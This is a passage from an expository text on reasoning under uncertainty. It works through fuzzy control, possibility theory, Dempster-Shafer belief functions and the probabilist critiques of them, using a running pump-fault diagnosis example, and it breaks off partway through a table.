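Engineers mostly use these connectives inside if-then rules. Take another pump, which is still running and keeps a pit from flooding. Its controller works with two rules:

1. If the casing is hot and the noise is low-pitched, run the pump slowly.
2. If the water is high, run the pump fast.

The first step, fuzzification, turns readings into degrees of membership. Let "hot" rise evenly from 0 at 50 °C to 1 at 100 °C, and "high" from 0 at 1 metre to 1 at 3 metres. A casing at 85 °C is hot to degree 0.7, a noise of 400 hertz is low-pitched to degree 0.4 as before, and water at 1.8 metres is high to degree 0.4.

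Next the controller fires the rules. The strength of a rule is the degree of its "if" part, here min(0.7, 0.4) = 0.4 for the first rule and 0.4 for the second. In the method that Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian introduced in 1975, the controller cuts each rule's conclusion off at the rule's strength and then aggregates the results by taking the maximum. For simplicity, consider only five speeds, as percentages of full speed:

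| | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Fast" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Slow", cut at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Fast", cut at 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Maximum of the two | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The motor needs a single speed, so the last step, defuzzification, reduces the bottom row to one number. A common method takes the average of the speeds, weighted by their degrees:

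(20 × 0.4 + 40 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.4) / 1.6 = 60

The pump runs at 60%, the only one of the five speeds that neither rule supports. If the water rises to 2.6 metres, the second rule fires at 0.8 and the speed climbs to about 69%. This gradual response is a large part of fuzzy control's appeal. The speed also depends on the choice of connective. With the product for "and", the first rule fires at only 0.28, and at the original water level the pump runs at about 65%.

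The controller blends the two recommendations into a single output, so an operator who sees only that output cannot tell whether the rules conflicted or how strongly. The output would still be 60% if both rules fired at full strength, or if there were no conflict and a single rule called for a medium speed.

In *Implicative and conjunctive fuzzy rules*, Ughetto, Dubois and Prade trace this to the kind of rule used. They interpret Mamdani's rules as collections of examples. Each rule supports some outputs, a degree of 0 means only that no rule supports that output, and more rules can only add outputs. But many expert rules are constraints, which exclude outputs. In one version of these constraint rules, a rule of strength 0.4 leaves every speed outside its conclusion possible to degree 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the rules are combined by taking the minimum.

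On that reading, each of the five speeds in the example ends up at 0.6. No speed satisfies both rules completely, and the missing 0.4 measures how badly the rules conflict. If the rules applied at full strength, all five speeds would drop to 0, which would show the designer that the rules contradict each other but leave the controller without a speed. Ughetto and his colleagues recommend choosing the kind of rule by how common its exceptions are. "The younger someone is, the more certainly they are single" is a constraint, because exceptions are rare. "The older someone is, the more possible it is that they have been married" only states a possibility, because plenty of old people never married.

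### From compromise to truth

In *La fusion d'informations imprécises*, a 1994 paper on merging imprecise information, Dubois and Prade distinguish combining preferences from combining information. Averaging makes sense for preferences, since a medium speed can be a sensible compromise between slow and fast. When combining information, the aim is to find out which sources are right, and there is no compromise between a failed seal and a failed bearing. If one expert says that a quantity is large and another that it is small, averaging their probabilities gives an expected value in the middle, which both experts reject. Dubois and Prade would rather choose the more reliable expert or, if nobody knows who that is, conclude that the quantity is large or small but not medium.

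Possibility theory can express that conclusion. Its central idea is older than Zadeh's paper. Between the 1940s and the 1970s, the English economist G. L. S. Shackle graded events by how much they would surprise a person, which amounts to grading their impossibility. The philosopher L. J. Cohen proposed degrees of provability for courts of law, where a claim and its opposite cannot both be provable to any extent. Necessity has the same property, so the mechanic's report, which makes a bearing failure certain to degree 0.6, cannot give any certainty to the opposite. In the same issue of Mathware & Soft Computing Magazine, Dubois and Prade also cite experiments suggesting that people sometimes reason about uncertainty by the rules of possibility theory rather than probability.

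Their 1994 paper shows how to get possibility degrees from experts. The interviewer asks for three nested intervals and attaches confidence levels of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 to them. For the lifetime of a bearing, an expert might answer 9,000 to 11,000 hours, 7,000 to 14,000 and 4,000 to 20,000. Lifetimes in the narrowest interval get possibility 1. Any other lifetime gets one minus the confidence in the widest interval that excludes it, which is 0.95 for 12,000 hours, 0.5 for 5,000 and 0.05 for 25,000. Many different probability curves fit the expert's answers, and an analyst who picks one for convenience adds information the expert never gave. *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, by Dubois and Prade, surveys other methods, including some for scales that only rank the answers.

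Possibility theory also cannot distinguish a coin you know nothing about from one you have tested and found fair. In an example that Dubois and Prade used against Cheeseman, you know nothing about one coin, and you have tossed another a million times and got heads half the time. You are equally unsure about the next toss of either coin, but you know far more about the second, and a probability of one half describes both. Possibility theory represents the unknown coin by giving heads and tails a possibility of 1 each. It has to represent the tested coin the same way, because heads and tails cannot both have a necessity above 0. Belief functions can separate the two coins by putting half the mass on each side of the tested coin and all the mass on the whole frame for the unknown one.

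### Merging two vague reports

A second mechanic saw the first pump before it stopped and reports "a slow leak". In this type of pump a failed seal typically leaks slowly, a failed valve leaks faster and a failed bearing hardly leaks at all. The two reports give these possibility distributions:

| Report | Valve | Seal | Bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A low-pitched noise" (π₁) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| "A slow leak" (π₂) | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 |

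If the reports were sharp sets, the engineer would take their intersection on trusting both mechanics, and their union on trusting only that one of them is right. For Dubois and Prade, no single rule suits every case, because each one rests on an assumption about the sources. With vague reports, a t-norm takes the place of the intersection and the matching "or" the place of the union:

| Rule | Valve | Seal | Bearing |
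|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Normalised minimum | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Normalised product | 0.175 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptive rule | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Taking the minimum assumes that both mechanics are reliable. It keeps the lower degree for each fault, on the view that whoever gives it is better informed about that fault. The first mechanic's report counts against the valve and the seal, and the second's against the bearing, so no fault keeps a possibility of 1, although one of the three parts must have failed. The highest remaining degree, 0.4, is the height of the intersection, written h, and measures how far the reports agree. A height of 1 means that some answer fits both reports fully, and 0 means that no answer fits both at all.

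The minimum alone gives incoherent results when the height is below 1. The necessity of a seal failure would be one minus the possibility of the other two faults, or 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is twice its possibility of 0.4. Dividing all the degrees by the height fixes this by making a seal failure fully possible, with a necessity of 0.5. However, this step keeps the assumption that both mechanics are reliable and, like Dempster's rule, discards the evidence that they may not be.

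Normalising is risky when the height is small. Suppose taking the minimum gives the seal a degree of 0.02 and the bearing 0.01. Dividing both by 0.02 gives 1 and 0.5, so the seal leads clearly. But if the bearing's degree were 0.03, the bearing would lead. Denœux warns against normalising in such cases, as do Dubois and Prade, because tiny changes in the reports can reverse the result.

Taking the maximum requires only that at least one mechanic is reliable. It leaves both the seal and the bearing fully possible and gives "seal or bearing" a necessity of 0.3, because the valve still has a possibility of 0.7. This conclusion is safer but of little use to the engineer.

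Dubois and Prade did not want users to have to pick a height at which to switch from one assumption to the other. Their adaptive rule treats the height as the degree to which it is certain that both sources are reliable:

π(θ) = max[ min(π₁(θ), π₂(θ)) / h , min(1 − h, max(π₁(θ), π₂(θ))) ]

The first part is the normalised minimum. The second is the maximum, capped at 1 − h, which is 0.6. For the valve, the first part gives 0.25 and the second gives min(0.6, 0.7) = 0.6, so the result is 0.6. The bearing also gets 0.6, and the seal stays at 1. The necessity of a seal failure is 0.4, down from 0.5 under the normalised minimum. The rule reduces to the minimum when the reports agree fully and to the maximum when they contradict each other completely.

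Agreement is an imperfect sign of reliability, however, since two mechanics can repeat the same mistaken hunch. The rule also gives a possibility of 1 wherever the overlap is highest, even if the overlap is slight, though the other answers then rate almost as high. When Dubois and Prade proposed the rule for sensors, they could cite only one elementary test, in which Deveughèle merged images from several cameras, and they said the approach needed far more testing. Delmotte, in *Un nouvel opérateur de fusion adaptatif*, complained that the existing possibilistic rules usually could not handle contradictory data rigorously. He proposed an operator that also uses information about the context and found in simulations that it was much more robust to conflict.

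### Redundant, independent and doubtful sources

The minimum and the product differ most when sources agree. Suppose the second mechanic had also reported "a low-pitched noise". The minimum of two identical reports is the same report, so the bearing keeps its necessity of 0.6. The product lowers the possibility of the valve to 0.01 and of the seal to 0.16, which raises the bearing's necessity to 0.84. This increase is justified if each mechanic heard the pump separately, but not if one was repeating the other.

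Dubois and Prade therefore recommend the minimum for experts, who often share background knowledge, and consider the product better suited to separate sensors. If nobody knows how far the sources overlap, the usual precaution, which Destercke and Dubois describe in *Idempotent merging of Belief Functions*, is to require a rule that leaves a repeated report unchanged, as the minimum does. The product has the practical advantage that, when normalised, it gives the same result in whatever order the reports arrive, as Denœux proves. The result of the normalised minimum can depend on the order, so users should take the minimum of all the reports first and normalise once at the end.

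An engineer who doubts a report can weaken it before merging it. Dubois and Prade, in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, represent the statement "A is certain to degree α" by giving the answers in A a possibility of 1 and all others 1 − α. For a vague report, this means raising every possibility below 1 − α to 1 − α. If the engineer is certain of the "slow leak" report only to degree 0.5, the bearing's possibility rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and those of the other two faults don't change. Taking the minimum with the first report then gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, which normalises to 0.2, 0.8 and 1, so the bearing now has the highest possibility. At α = 0 every fault has a possibility of 1 and the report has no effect, much as with full discounting in Dempster-Shafer theory.

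Sometimes the engineer knows only that one source is better than the other. Dubois and Prade give the example of finding out a man's age. His baldness suggests that he is over fifty, but his identity card should prevail if the two conflict. Their rule sets α equal to the height, which weakens the less reliable report to the extent that it conflicts with the better one. If the first mechanic is the better source, α = 0.4 raises the possibility of the bearing in the second report to 0.6. After merging and normalising, the possibilities are about 0.17 for the valve, 0.67 for the seal and 1 for the bearing.

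The rule can also lose information. If the second mechanic is the better source, the first report's values of 0.1 for the valve and 0.4 for the seal both rise to 0.6, and the minimum is then 0.6 for each. Both reports rank the seal above the valve, but the merged result ranks them equally.

With many sources, assuming that all of them are reliable usually leads to a contradiction, while assuming that only one is reliable gives almost no information. Dubois and Prade suggest assuming that j of them are reliable, without specifying which. With the minimum as "and", the merged degree of each answer is the j-th highest degree that the sources give it. Suppose a third mechanic reports that "the flow faded gradually", which gives the valve 0.3, the seal 1 and the bearing 0.6. If two of the three mechanics are reliable, the merged degrees are 0.3 for the valve, 1 for the seal and 0.6 for the bearing.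 If all three are reliable, the merged degrees are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 before normalisation. If j is unknown, an extended adaptive rule estimates it from the sizes of the largest group of sources that agree fully and the largest group that agree at least partly.

### Choosing which part to open

Smets needed pignistic probabilities before his engineer could act. Possibility theory can do without them if possibilities and the values of outcomes lie on a common scale. Zadeh had asked in 1978 for axioms that would put possibility on the same footing as subjective probability, and Dubois and Prade later derived two decision criteria from axioms about a person's preferences between actions. The pessimistic criterion scores an action by its worst outcome among the reasonably possible ones:

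W(action) = the smallest value, over all answers θ, of max(1 − π(θ), u(action, θ))

Here u is the value of the outcome. Suppose that opening the failed part is worth 1 and opening a sound part is worth 0.3. After the first two reports, the adaptive rule gives a degree of possibility of 1 to the seal and 0.6 to the valve and the bearing. If the engineer opens the seal, the seal contributes 1 and the valve and the bearing each contribute max(0.4, 0.3) = 0.4, so the score is 0.4. Opening the valve or the bearing scores only 0.3, because it is fully possible that the seal is the failed part, and opening another part would then be worth 0.3. The engineer therefore starts with the seal.

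Under this criterion, good outcomes cannot make up for bad ones, which contradicts expected utility theory. Dubois and Prade defend it for one-time decisions on a coarse scale where each step up is a large improvement. Opening one broken pump may fit that description. A company that repairs a thousand pumps a year can offset losses on some with gains on others, so its engineers have reason to prefer averages.

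## The probabilists' case against both

Some statisticians and computer scientists hold that probability is all anyone needs to reason about uncertainty. Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, wrote that the new schemes for uncertainty in artificial intelligence, including belief functions and fuzzy logic, were "at best unnecessary and at worst misleading". The British statistician Dennis Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, claimed as a challenge that probability can do anything the alternatives can do, and do it better. Verbert, Babuška and De Schutter (2017), in *Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer reasoning for knowledge-based fault diagnosis*, quote him as calling probability "the only sensible description of uncertainty".

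### One number for everything

Cheeseman thought the rival theories came from the mistaken view that a probability is the share of past cases in which something happened. On that view, a one-off question has no probability, so anyone who faces one needs another theory. He went back to an older definition, in which probability measures how strongly someone believes a proposition given particular evidence. Two people with different evidence can then hold different probabilities without either being wrong.

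Cheeseman answers the complaint about ignorance with the example of a black box that outputs decimal digits. Before it starts, the probability that the first digit is 7 is 0.1. After 10,000 digits, with each numeral appearing 1,000 times in no noticeable order, the probability that the next digit is 7 is still 0.1. However, more evidence could now change that number much less, since its standard deviation has fallen from very large to about 0.003. Someone who has to decide at once makes the same choice in both situations, so Cheeseman thinks the single number is enough. The standard deviation matters only to someone who could collect more evidence first.

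Lindley called this kind of move "extending the conversation". In Saffiotti's example, from *An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty*, "about 60%" can become a probability of 0.5 that the true value is 0.6, and 0.25 each that it is 0.5 or 0.7. The same move distinguishes Dubois and Prade's two coins, because the spread of possible biases is wide for the untested coin and very narrow for the tested one.

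Smets's guard, who had to bet on the states of two circuits, is harder to deal with, because the guard's probabilities depended on how the manual divided up the options. Cheeseman replies that such divisions are arbitrary only when the options mean nothing. If a ship is lost somewhere in the Atlantic, equal areas deserve equal probabilities. If its captain has orders to sail to a particular latitude, and interference scrambles the number, equal ranges of latitude deserve equal probabilities instead. In both cases, knowledge of the situation determines the division. The guard has no such knowledge, so Cheeseman would say that the guard's problem is not fully defined. Smets, however, built his model for problems of that kind.

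Cheeseman is more convincing about the uncommitted remainder. The designers of MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing infections, described an expert who accepted a probability of 0.7 for streptococcus given three laboratory findings, but denied that the same findings supported "not streptococcus" to degree 0.3. A belief function would avoid this by assigning the 0.3 to the whole frame. Cheeseman instead considers the prior probability. If streptococcus causes 1% of such infections, the findings raise its probability from 0.01 to 0.7 and lower that of "not streptococcus" from 0.99 to 0.3, so the 0.3 need not be read as evidence against streptococcus. This works if someone can supply the 1%. Where the expert can't, Cheeseman would start from equal probabilities or from data, and he expects plentiful evidence to outweigh any error in the starting values.

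### Bets and penalties

These replies rest on theorems meant to rule out every alternative. Cheeseman relies on one by the physicist Richard Cox. It assumes that a single real number measures the plausibility of each proposition, that the numbers agree with logic at the extremes, that a proposition's plausibility falls as its opposite's rises, and that equivalent problems get equal answers whatever the order of the steps. Under conditions like these, the numbers must follow the rules of probability. The theorem does not cover belief functions because they use two numbers for each proposition.

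In the coherence argument, which goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, beliefs serve as betting prices. After the first pump sensor's signal, the engineer's belief is 0 that the valve has failed, 0 that the seal has, and 0.8 that one of them has. Suppose the engineer will buy or sell, at a price equal to the belief, a ticket that pays 1 if the proposition is true. An opponent buys the valve ticket and the seal ticket for 0 each and sells the engineer the "valve or seal" ticket for 0.8. If either part has failed, the engineer collects 1 from the opponent and pays 1 back. If the bearing has failed, no ticket pays. The engineer loses 0.8 in every case. To rule out such a guaranteed loss, the price of "valve or seal" must equal the sum of the other two prices, which is the addition rule of probability.

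Lindley also used scoring rules, which penalize a person for being wrong. Suppose the penalty for each stated number is its squared distance from the truth, counted as 1 or 0. The engineer gives "bearing" a belief of 0 and "not the bearing" 0.8. If the bearing has failed, the penalty is 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, and if it has not, the penalty is 0 + 0.04 = 0.04. Stating 0.1 and 0.9 would have given penalties of 1.62 and 0.02, which are lower in both cases. Any pair that does not add up to 1 can be beaten in this way.

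The philosopher John Norton objects in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* that such proofs deduce a contingent conclusion, so their premises must already contain it. The choice of penalty supports his objection. If the penalty is the plain distance instead of its square, the engineer's 0 and 0.8 receive a total penalty of 1.8 in one case and 0.2 in the other, and so do 0.1 and 0.9. With that penalty, no pair scores better than another in both cases.

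The betting argument relies on the premise that the engineer will buy and sell at the same price. Shafer rejected this premise, as did Walley (1996), who favoured a theory of "coherent lower previsions". In this theory, the highest price a person would pay for a ticket can be below the lowest price at which they would sell it. An opponent cannot exploit an engineer who would pay 0 for the valve ticket but sell it only for 1.

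Jean-Yves Jaffray changed the terms of the ticket so that it pays only if the information that finally comes in implies the proposition. If that information is "valve or seal", the "valve or seal" ticket pays and the separate valve and seal tickets do not, so the price of the first need not equal the sum of the other two. Jaffray showed that the prices that avoid a sure loss on these terms are exactly the belief functions. Avoiding sure loss therefore singles out probability only if someone will eventually open the pump and settle every ticket. Different criteria of coherence also don't always correspond to different measures of uncertainty, as Corsi, Flaminio and Hosni (2023) show in *A logico-geometric comparison of coherence for non-additive uncertainty measures*.

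Davis adds in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* that Cox's and de Finetti's theorems establish that some probabilistic model fits a rational reasoner, but not that anyone can find a useful one.

### Words without sharp edges

In 1986 Zadeh answered the probabilists with a paper in which he took "a negative view" of whether probability was sufficient for artificial intelligence. He objected that probability theory requires sharply defined events and exact numbers, and so cannot express the meaning of words such as "small", "most" or "likely". In *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, a magazine symposium (Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, 1994), he set a test with two rules: if X is small, Z is very likely to be large, and if X is large, Z is not likely to be large. He then asked how probable it is that Z is large when X is medium.

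Cheeseman already had an account of vague words, in which an object belongs to a class to the extent that its features would be likely in a member of that class. This doesn't fit ordinary usage well, because an age that few people have would count as less young just because it is rare. An opinion poll about who counts as young does better, but Dubois and Prade had pointed out that it leads back to membership degrees. In a second paper, *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (1985), Cheeseman maintained that the fuzzy and probabilistic approaches use the same representation, and that probability assumes less where their calculations differ.

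Zadeh's test partly supports each side. Neither rule covers a medium X, so any answer depends on assuming that medium behaves like something between small and large. Fuzzy logic builds this assumption in, and a statistician could make it too by fitting a curve. But the statistician would first have to turn "very likely" into a number, and probability theory doesn't help with that. Zadeh admitted that his own method could return probabilities too vague to be informative, and that it could require heavy computation.

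### Urns and dice

The probabilists also made a more specific charge against belief functions, that their numbers do not match the frequencies found by counting. In *Confidence Factors, Empiricism and the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, first presented in 1985, Lemmer (2013) imagines an urn of balls with hidden labels a, b or c. Balls labelled a are light and the rest are heavy. Balls labelled a or b are red and the rest are blue. One sensor weighs the balls, another detects their colour, and neither makes mistakes.

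Suppose that 50% of the balls are a, 30% are b and 20% are c. The weight sensor finds half the balls light, which gives masses of 0.5 to {a} and 0.5 to {b, c}. The colour sensor gives 0.8 to {a, b} and 0.2 to {c}. Taken separately, both belief functions are right about the urn, because every label's true share lies between its belief and its plausibility. Dempster's rule combines them as follows:

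| | Red (0.8): {a, b} | Blue (0.2): {c} |
|---|---|---|
| Light (0.5): {a} | {a}: 0.4 | contradiction: 0.1 |
| Heavy (0.5): {b, c} | {b}: 0.4 | {c}: 0.1 |

Rescaling gives 0.44 for a, 0.44 for b and 0.11 for c. All the mass is on single labels, so belief equals plausibility and the result looks exact, but all three figures are wrong. The error comes from the top right cell. No ball is both light and blue, so two accurate sensors can't contradict each other, but the rule counts them as doing so one time in ten and discards those cases.

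Lemmer shows that the combined belief in a is at least as large as its true share only if the urn contains no c. He could make an urn that fits Dempster's rule only by assigning the true labels last. He let the sensors label blank balls at random, discarded the balls with contradictory labels, and chose each remaining ball's true label from the overlap between the sensors' labels.

Fung and Chong (2013), in *Metaprobability and Dempster-Shafer In Evidential Reasoning*, get a similar result from a die. In a long series of throws, one sensor reports that half come up even. In another series, a second sensor reports that half come up 3 or lower. The only number that is both even and 3 or lower is 2, so Dempster's rule gives it a mass of 0.5 × 0.5 and puts its probability at exactly 0.25. A fair die, which gives 2 a probability of 1/6, would have produced the same reports, and so would a die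 that never lands on 2. Fung and Chong prefer to put probabilities on the possible biases of the die and update those by Bayes's theorem, which doesn't rule out any bias that fits both reports.

They blame the error on a violation of the requirement for distinct evidence, since both reports describe the same die. This is also the natural defence of Dempster's rule, because two statistics about one population are not independent sources. The pump sensor's 0.8 is a frequency too, but it describes how often the sensor works, which is unrelated to which part has failed. For a single ball drawn from the urn, the sensors combine correctly, since a ball that is light and red must be a.

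According to Kłopotek and Matuszewski (2017), in *Evidence Against Evidence Theory (?!)*, Smets offered a broader defence, that the theory is meant for cases where we don't know whether probabilities exist, not cases where they exist but we know them poorly. Kłopotek and Matuszewski find this unacceptable for computing, because databases hold things that can be counted. If the theory describes human reasoning, they want to see untrained people combine two experts' opinions and arrive at Dempster's results, and they know of no such experiment. Lemmer's objection still applies to any engineer who derives masses from error statistics and reads the combined result as a range of frequencies.

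### Killers, prisoners and two kinds of belief

Judea Pearl argued in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990) that the probability that the evidence proves a claim is a poor basis for decisions, partly because such probabilities fail in reasoning by cases.

Kłopotek and Matuszewski retell an example from Smets that shows the problem. Someone will choose one of three killers, and we don't know how. Each killer has a private random device that picks a gun with probability 0.2 and a knife with probability 0.8. If we knew the killer, our belief in a gun would be 0.2, whoever it was. While we don't know, the evidence proves a gun only if all three devices pick one, so the Dempster-Shafer belief is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, whereas a Bayesian would still give a gun a probability of 0.2.

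Smets defended the 0.008 by arguing that the person choosing might be hostile and look at the devices first, in which case 0.008 is the chance that a bet on the gun wins whatever the chooser does. Kłopotek and Matuszewski try to refute him by adding three physicians, each of whom lets a gunshot victim die with probability 0.8. They calculate that Dempster's rule then gives "gun, and the victim dies" far more belief than a hostile chooser would allow. But their sum includes mass on the gun that leaves the victim's fate open. Without that mass, the rule gives 0.008 × 0.8³, exactly what a hostile chooser would allow. So Smets's defence holds, but it justifies 0.008 only as an extremely cautious figure. If the person chooses before the devices run, the chance of a gun is 0.2 however they choose.

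The three prisoners problem raises a different difficulty. Shafer blamed the guard's habit of never naming Art, so suppose that Art includes the guard's behaviour in the frame. If Bob is to die, the guard must name Carl, and if Carl is to die, the guard must name Bob. If Art is to die, the guard can name either, and Art doesn't know which he would choose. Each of the three cases gets a mass of 1/3, and in the last case the mass covers both possible answers. The guard names Carl. Dempster's rule then removes the case in which Carl dies and moves the whole 1/3 for Art's death to "Art dies and the guard names Carl". After rescaling, the belief and plausibility of Art's death are both 1/2.

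Let q be the unknown probability that the guard names Carl when Art is to die. By Bayes's theorem, Art's probability of dying is

(q × 1/3) / (q × 1/3 + 1/3) = q / (1 + q)

The probability is 1/3 if the guard tosses a coin, and it can be anything from 0 to 1/2 depending on q. Art knows nothing about q, yet Dempster-Shafer theory, which is meant to represent ignorance, gives the single number 1/2, the top of that range.

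Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin, in *Two Views of Belief* (1992), attribute such results to confusing two uses of the same mathematics. If a belief is a lower bound on a probability, the right update is the range of conditional probabilities that the bounds allow, which for Art runs from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule makes sense only if a belief summarises what a piece of evidence contributes, separately from any prior opinion. Art started from probabilities and bounds on them, so the rule did not apply.

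Belief functions need care even as summaries of evidence. In his 1976 book, Shafer suggested giving each answer a plausibility in proportion to how likely it makes the observation. Suppose a coin comes from either machine A, whose coins land heads 80% of the time, or machine B, whose coins land heads 20% of the time. One head gives A a plausibility of 1 and B 0.25, which means a mass of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on the frame. One tail gives the reverse. Dempster's rule combines the two tosses into 3/7 on A, 3/7 on B and 1/7 on the frame. But a head and a tail together are equally likely from either machine, so if we treat the two tosses as one observation, all the mass goes on the frame. Kłopotek and Matuszewski report this kind of mismatch as one of Halpern and Fagin's main criticisms. Summarising each toss by ordinary probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2 for the head and the reverse for the tail, removes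 the mismatch because they combine to one half each, but it also loses the distinction between ignorance and even odds.

Shafer did not think any rule could replace the work of setting up a problem. In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1987), he described belief functions as a looser way of using probability. He added that they too need more structure than a list of if-then rules provides, because someone has to design an argument from probability.

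### Elkan's theorem

The best-known attack on fuzzy logic came from the computer scientist Charles Elkan. Engineers had great success with fuzzy controllers, and Elkan (1993), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, put this down to their small sets of adjustable rules, for which he thought fuzzy logic inessential. He also offered a proof that the logic itself collapses. It uses Zadeh's minimum, maximum and one-minus, and adds one assumption about t(A), the degree of truth of a statement A:

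t(A) = t(B) whenever A and B are logically equivalent

In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" can be written as "not (A and not B)" or as "B, or neither A nor B". By Elkan's theorem, if these two forms count as equivalent, then any two statements A and B satisfy t(B) = t(A) or t(B) = 1 − t(A).

To prove it, let a and b be the two degrees. The first version of the rule has degree max(1 − a, b), and the second has degree max(b, min(1 − a, 1 − b)). Suppose that a is smaller than b and b is at most 0.5. Then the first version has degree 1 − a and the second has degree 1 − b, which is smaller. Equivalent statements must have equal degrees, so a cannot be smaller than b when b is at most 0.5.

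The same argument works with "not A" in place of A, with "not B" in place of B, and with the two statements exchanged, which excludes seven more arrangements. The smaller of a and 1 − a must equal the smaller of b and 1 − b, because neither is above 0.5 and, if they differed, one of the eight excluded arrangements would hold. So b is either a or 1 − a. If any statement is wholly true, every other statement must therefore have degree 1 or 0, as in classical two-valued logic.

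Dubois, Prade and Smets replied in the symposium that the assumption about equivalent statements, in the strong form Elkan needs, has nothing to do with fuzzy logic. If the noise is low-pitched to degree 0.4 and the casing is cool to degree 0.3, "not (cool and not low-pitched)" has degree 0.7, but "low-pitched, or neither cool nor low-pitched" has degree 0.6. The second statement amounts to the first plus the claim that the noise is either low-pitched or not. In ordinary logic that claim is always true and adds nothing, but in fuzzy logic it has degree 0.6, which lowers the result. Elkan's equivalence therefore assumes the law of excluded middle, which fuzzy logicians reject for vague words.

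Elkan had foreseen part of this reply. Intuitionistic logic also drops the law of excluded middle, but his proof still works there, because intuitionistic logic accepts the double negation of that law and two fuzzy negations cancel out. Fuzzy logicians have to restrict themselves to equivalences that follow from minimum, maximum and one-minus alone, which Elkan thought too weak for much reasoning. Dubois, Prade and Smets cited R. C. T. Lee, who had shown more than twenty years earlier that if every premise of a resolution step, a standard form of automated inference, is true to a degree above 0.5, the conclusion's degree of truth lies between the premises' lowest and highest degrees.

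Later logicians sided with fuzzy logic's defenders on Elkan's theorem. A review of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001) calls the collapse to two truth values almost obvious once fuzzy logic is required to keep classical logic's equivalences. Bělohlávek and Klir's *On Elkan's theorems* (2007) clarified the theorem's meaning with simpler proofs. Serchuk's *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic* also rejects the paradox, but points out that refuting Elkan doesn't show that fuzzy logic is the right model of vagueness.

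### The watermelon

In Elkan's other example, a watermelon is defined as a melon that is red inside and green outside. For one melon, the evidence for red inside has strength 0.5 and the evidence for green outside has strength 0.8. Taking the minimum gives "watermelon" a strength of 0.5. Elkan thinks it should be higher, because the two findings reinforce each other.

Dubois, Prade and Smets answer that no probabilist could accept a value above the minimum either, as Elkan's example requires, since a conjunction is never more probable than its less probable part. If 50 of 100 melons are red inside and 80 are green outside, at most 50 are both, so the minimum is the highest value that probability allows. Seeing a green skin may well raise the probability of red flesh, but then the 0.5 assigned to red flesh has to rise too.

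They also object that Elkan treats strength of evidence as a degree of truth. Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel, who took the probabilists' side in the symposium, also treat it this way when they complain that fuzzy logic makes a passenger missing after a plane crash both dead and alive to degree 0.5. Elkan was not persuaded that the distinction between partial truth and uncertainty was so well defined, or so important.

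The example does support Elkan's general point that no fixed formula gives the strength of a conjunction from the strengths of its parts. If 50 of the 100 melons are red inside and 80 are green outside, the number that are both could be 50 if every red one is green, 40 if the two features are independent, or 30 if they overlap as little as possible.

His opponents agree, since degrees of belief calculated like degrees of truth can only be plain true or false. One operation can still be calculated from the parts alone in each theory: "not" for probability, "or" for possibility, and "and" for necessity. Zadeh met the same obstacle with expert systems whose rules carry probabilities. Even if the probabilities of two rules are known, the probability of the rule that joins them can't be calculated without assuming something about how they are related, and he considered the usual assumptions hard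 to justify.

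## The case for a theory that contains both

Dempster's rule can merge reports from two sensors, and possibility theory can merge reports from two mechanics, but the engineer started with one of each: a sensor that signals "valve or seal" and may be faulty, and a mechanic who heard "a low-pitched noise". Denœux argued in 2020 that belief functions and possibility theory suit different kinds of evidence and are not competitors. The sensor's message is crisp, meaning that its set of answers has a sharp boundary, but its source is unreliable. The mechanic may be fully reliable, but his description is vague. Other evidence is both unreliable and vague, so Denœux wanted a theory that covers all three cases. He found the outline of one in a 1979 paper by Zadeh, which few people had followed up and which called evidence with both defects "evidence of the second kind".

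### Nested sets

The two theories are closely linked. Every possibility distribution corresponds to exactly one consonant mass function, one whose sets are nested inside each other. To find it, list the answers from the most to the least possible, θ₁ to θₙ, and take differences:

m({θ₁, …, θᵢ}) = π(θᵢ) − π(θᵢ₊₁) for i below n

m(Θ) = π(θₙ)

The mechanic's report gave the bearing a possibility of 1, the seal 0.4 and the valve 0.1. The formula assigns a mass of 0.6 to {B}, 0.3 to {S, B} and 0.1 to the whole frame.

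Under this mass function, the plausibility of every proposition equals its original possibility. To prove this, take any proposition A and let θₖ be its first member on the list, which is also its most possible. The nested sets with fewer than k answers contain no member of A, and all the others contain θₖ. The plausibility of A is therefore the sum of the differences from π(θₖ) onwards. Each subtracted term cancels with the first term of the next difference, which leaves π(θₖ), the possibility of A. Belief then equals necessity, because belief in A is one minus the plausibility of not-A, and the necessity of A is one minus the possibility of not-A.

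The link also holds in the other direction. If sets are nested and one of them shares an answer with A, so do all the larger ones. The sets compatible with "A or C" are then either those compatible with A or those compatible with C, whichever group is larger. So the plausibility of "A or C" is the larger of the two plausibilities, as possibility theory requires.

### Same numbers, two rules

Some writers have concluded that possibility theory is a branch of Dempster-Shafer theory. Denœux disagrees, because a theory of evidence also needs a way to combine reports, and Dempster's rule does not keep the sets nested. His example has four possible answers and two independent sources:

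| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Second source | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
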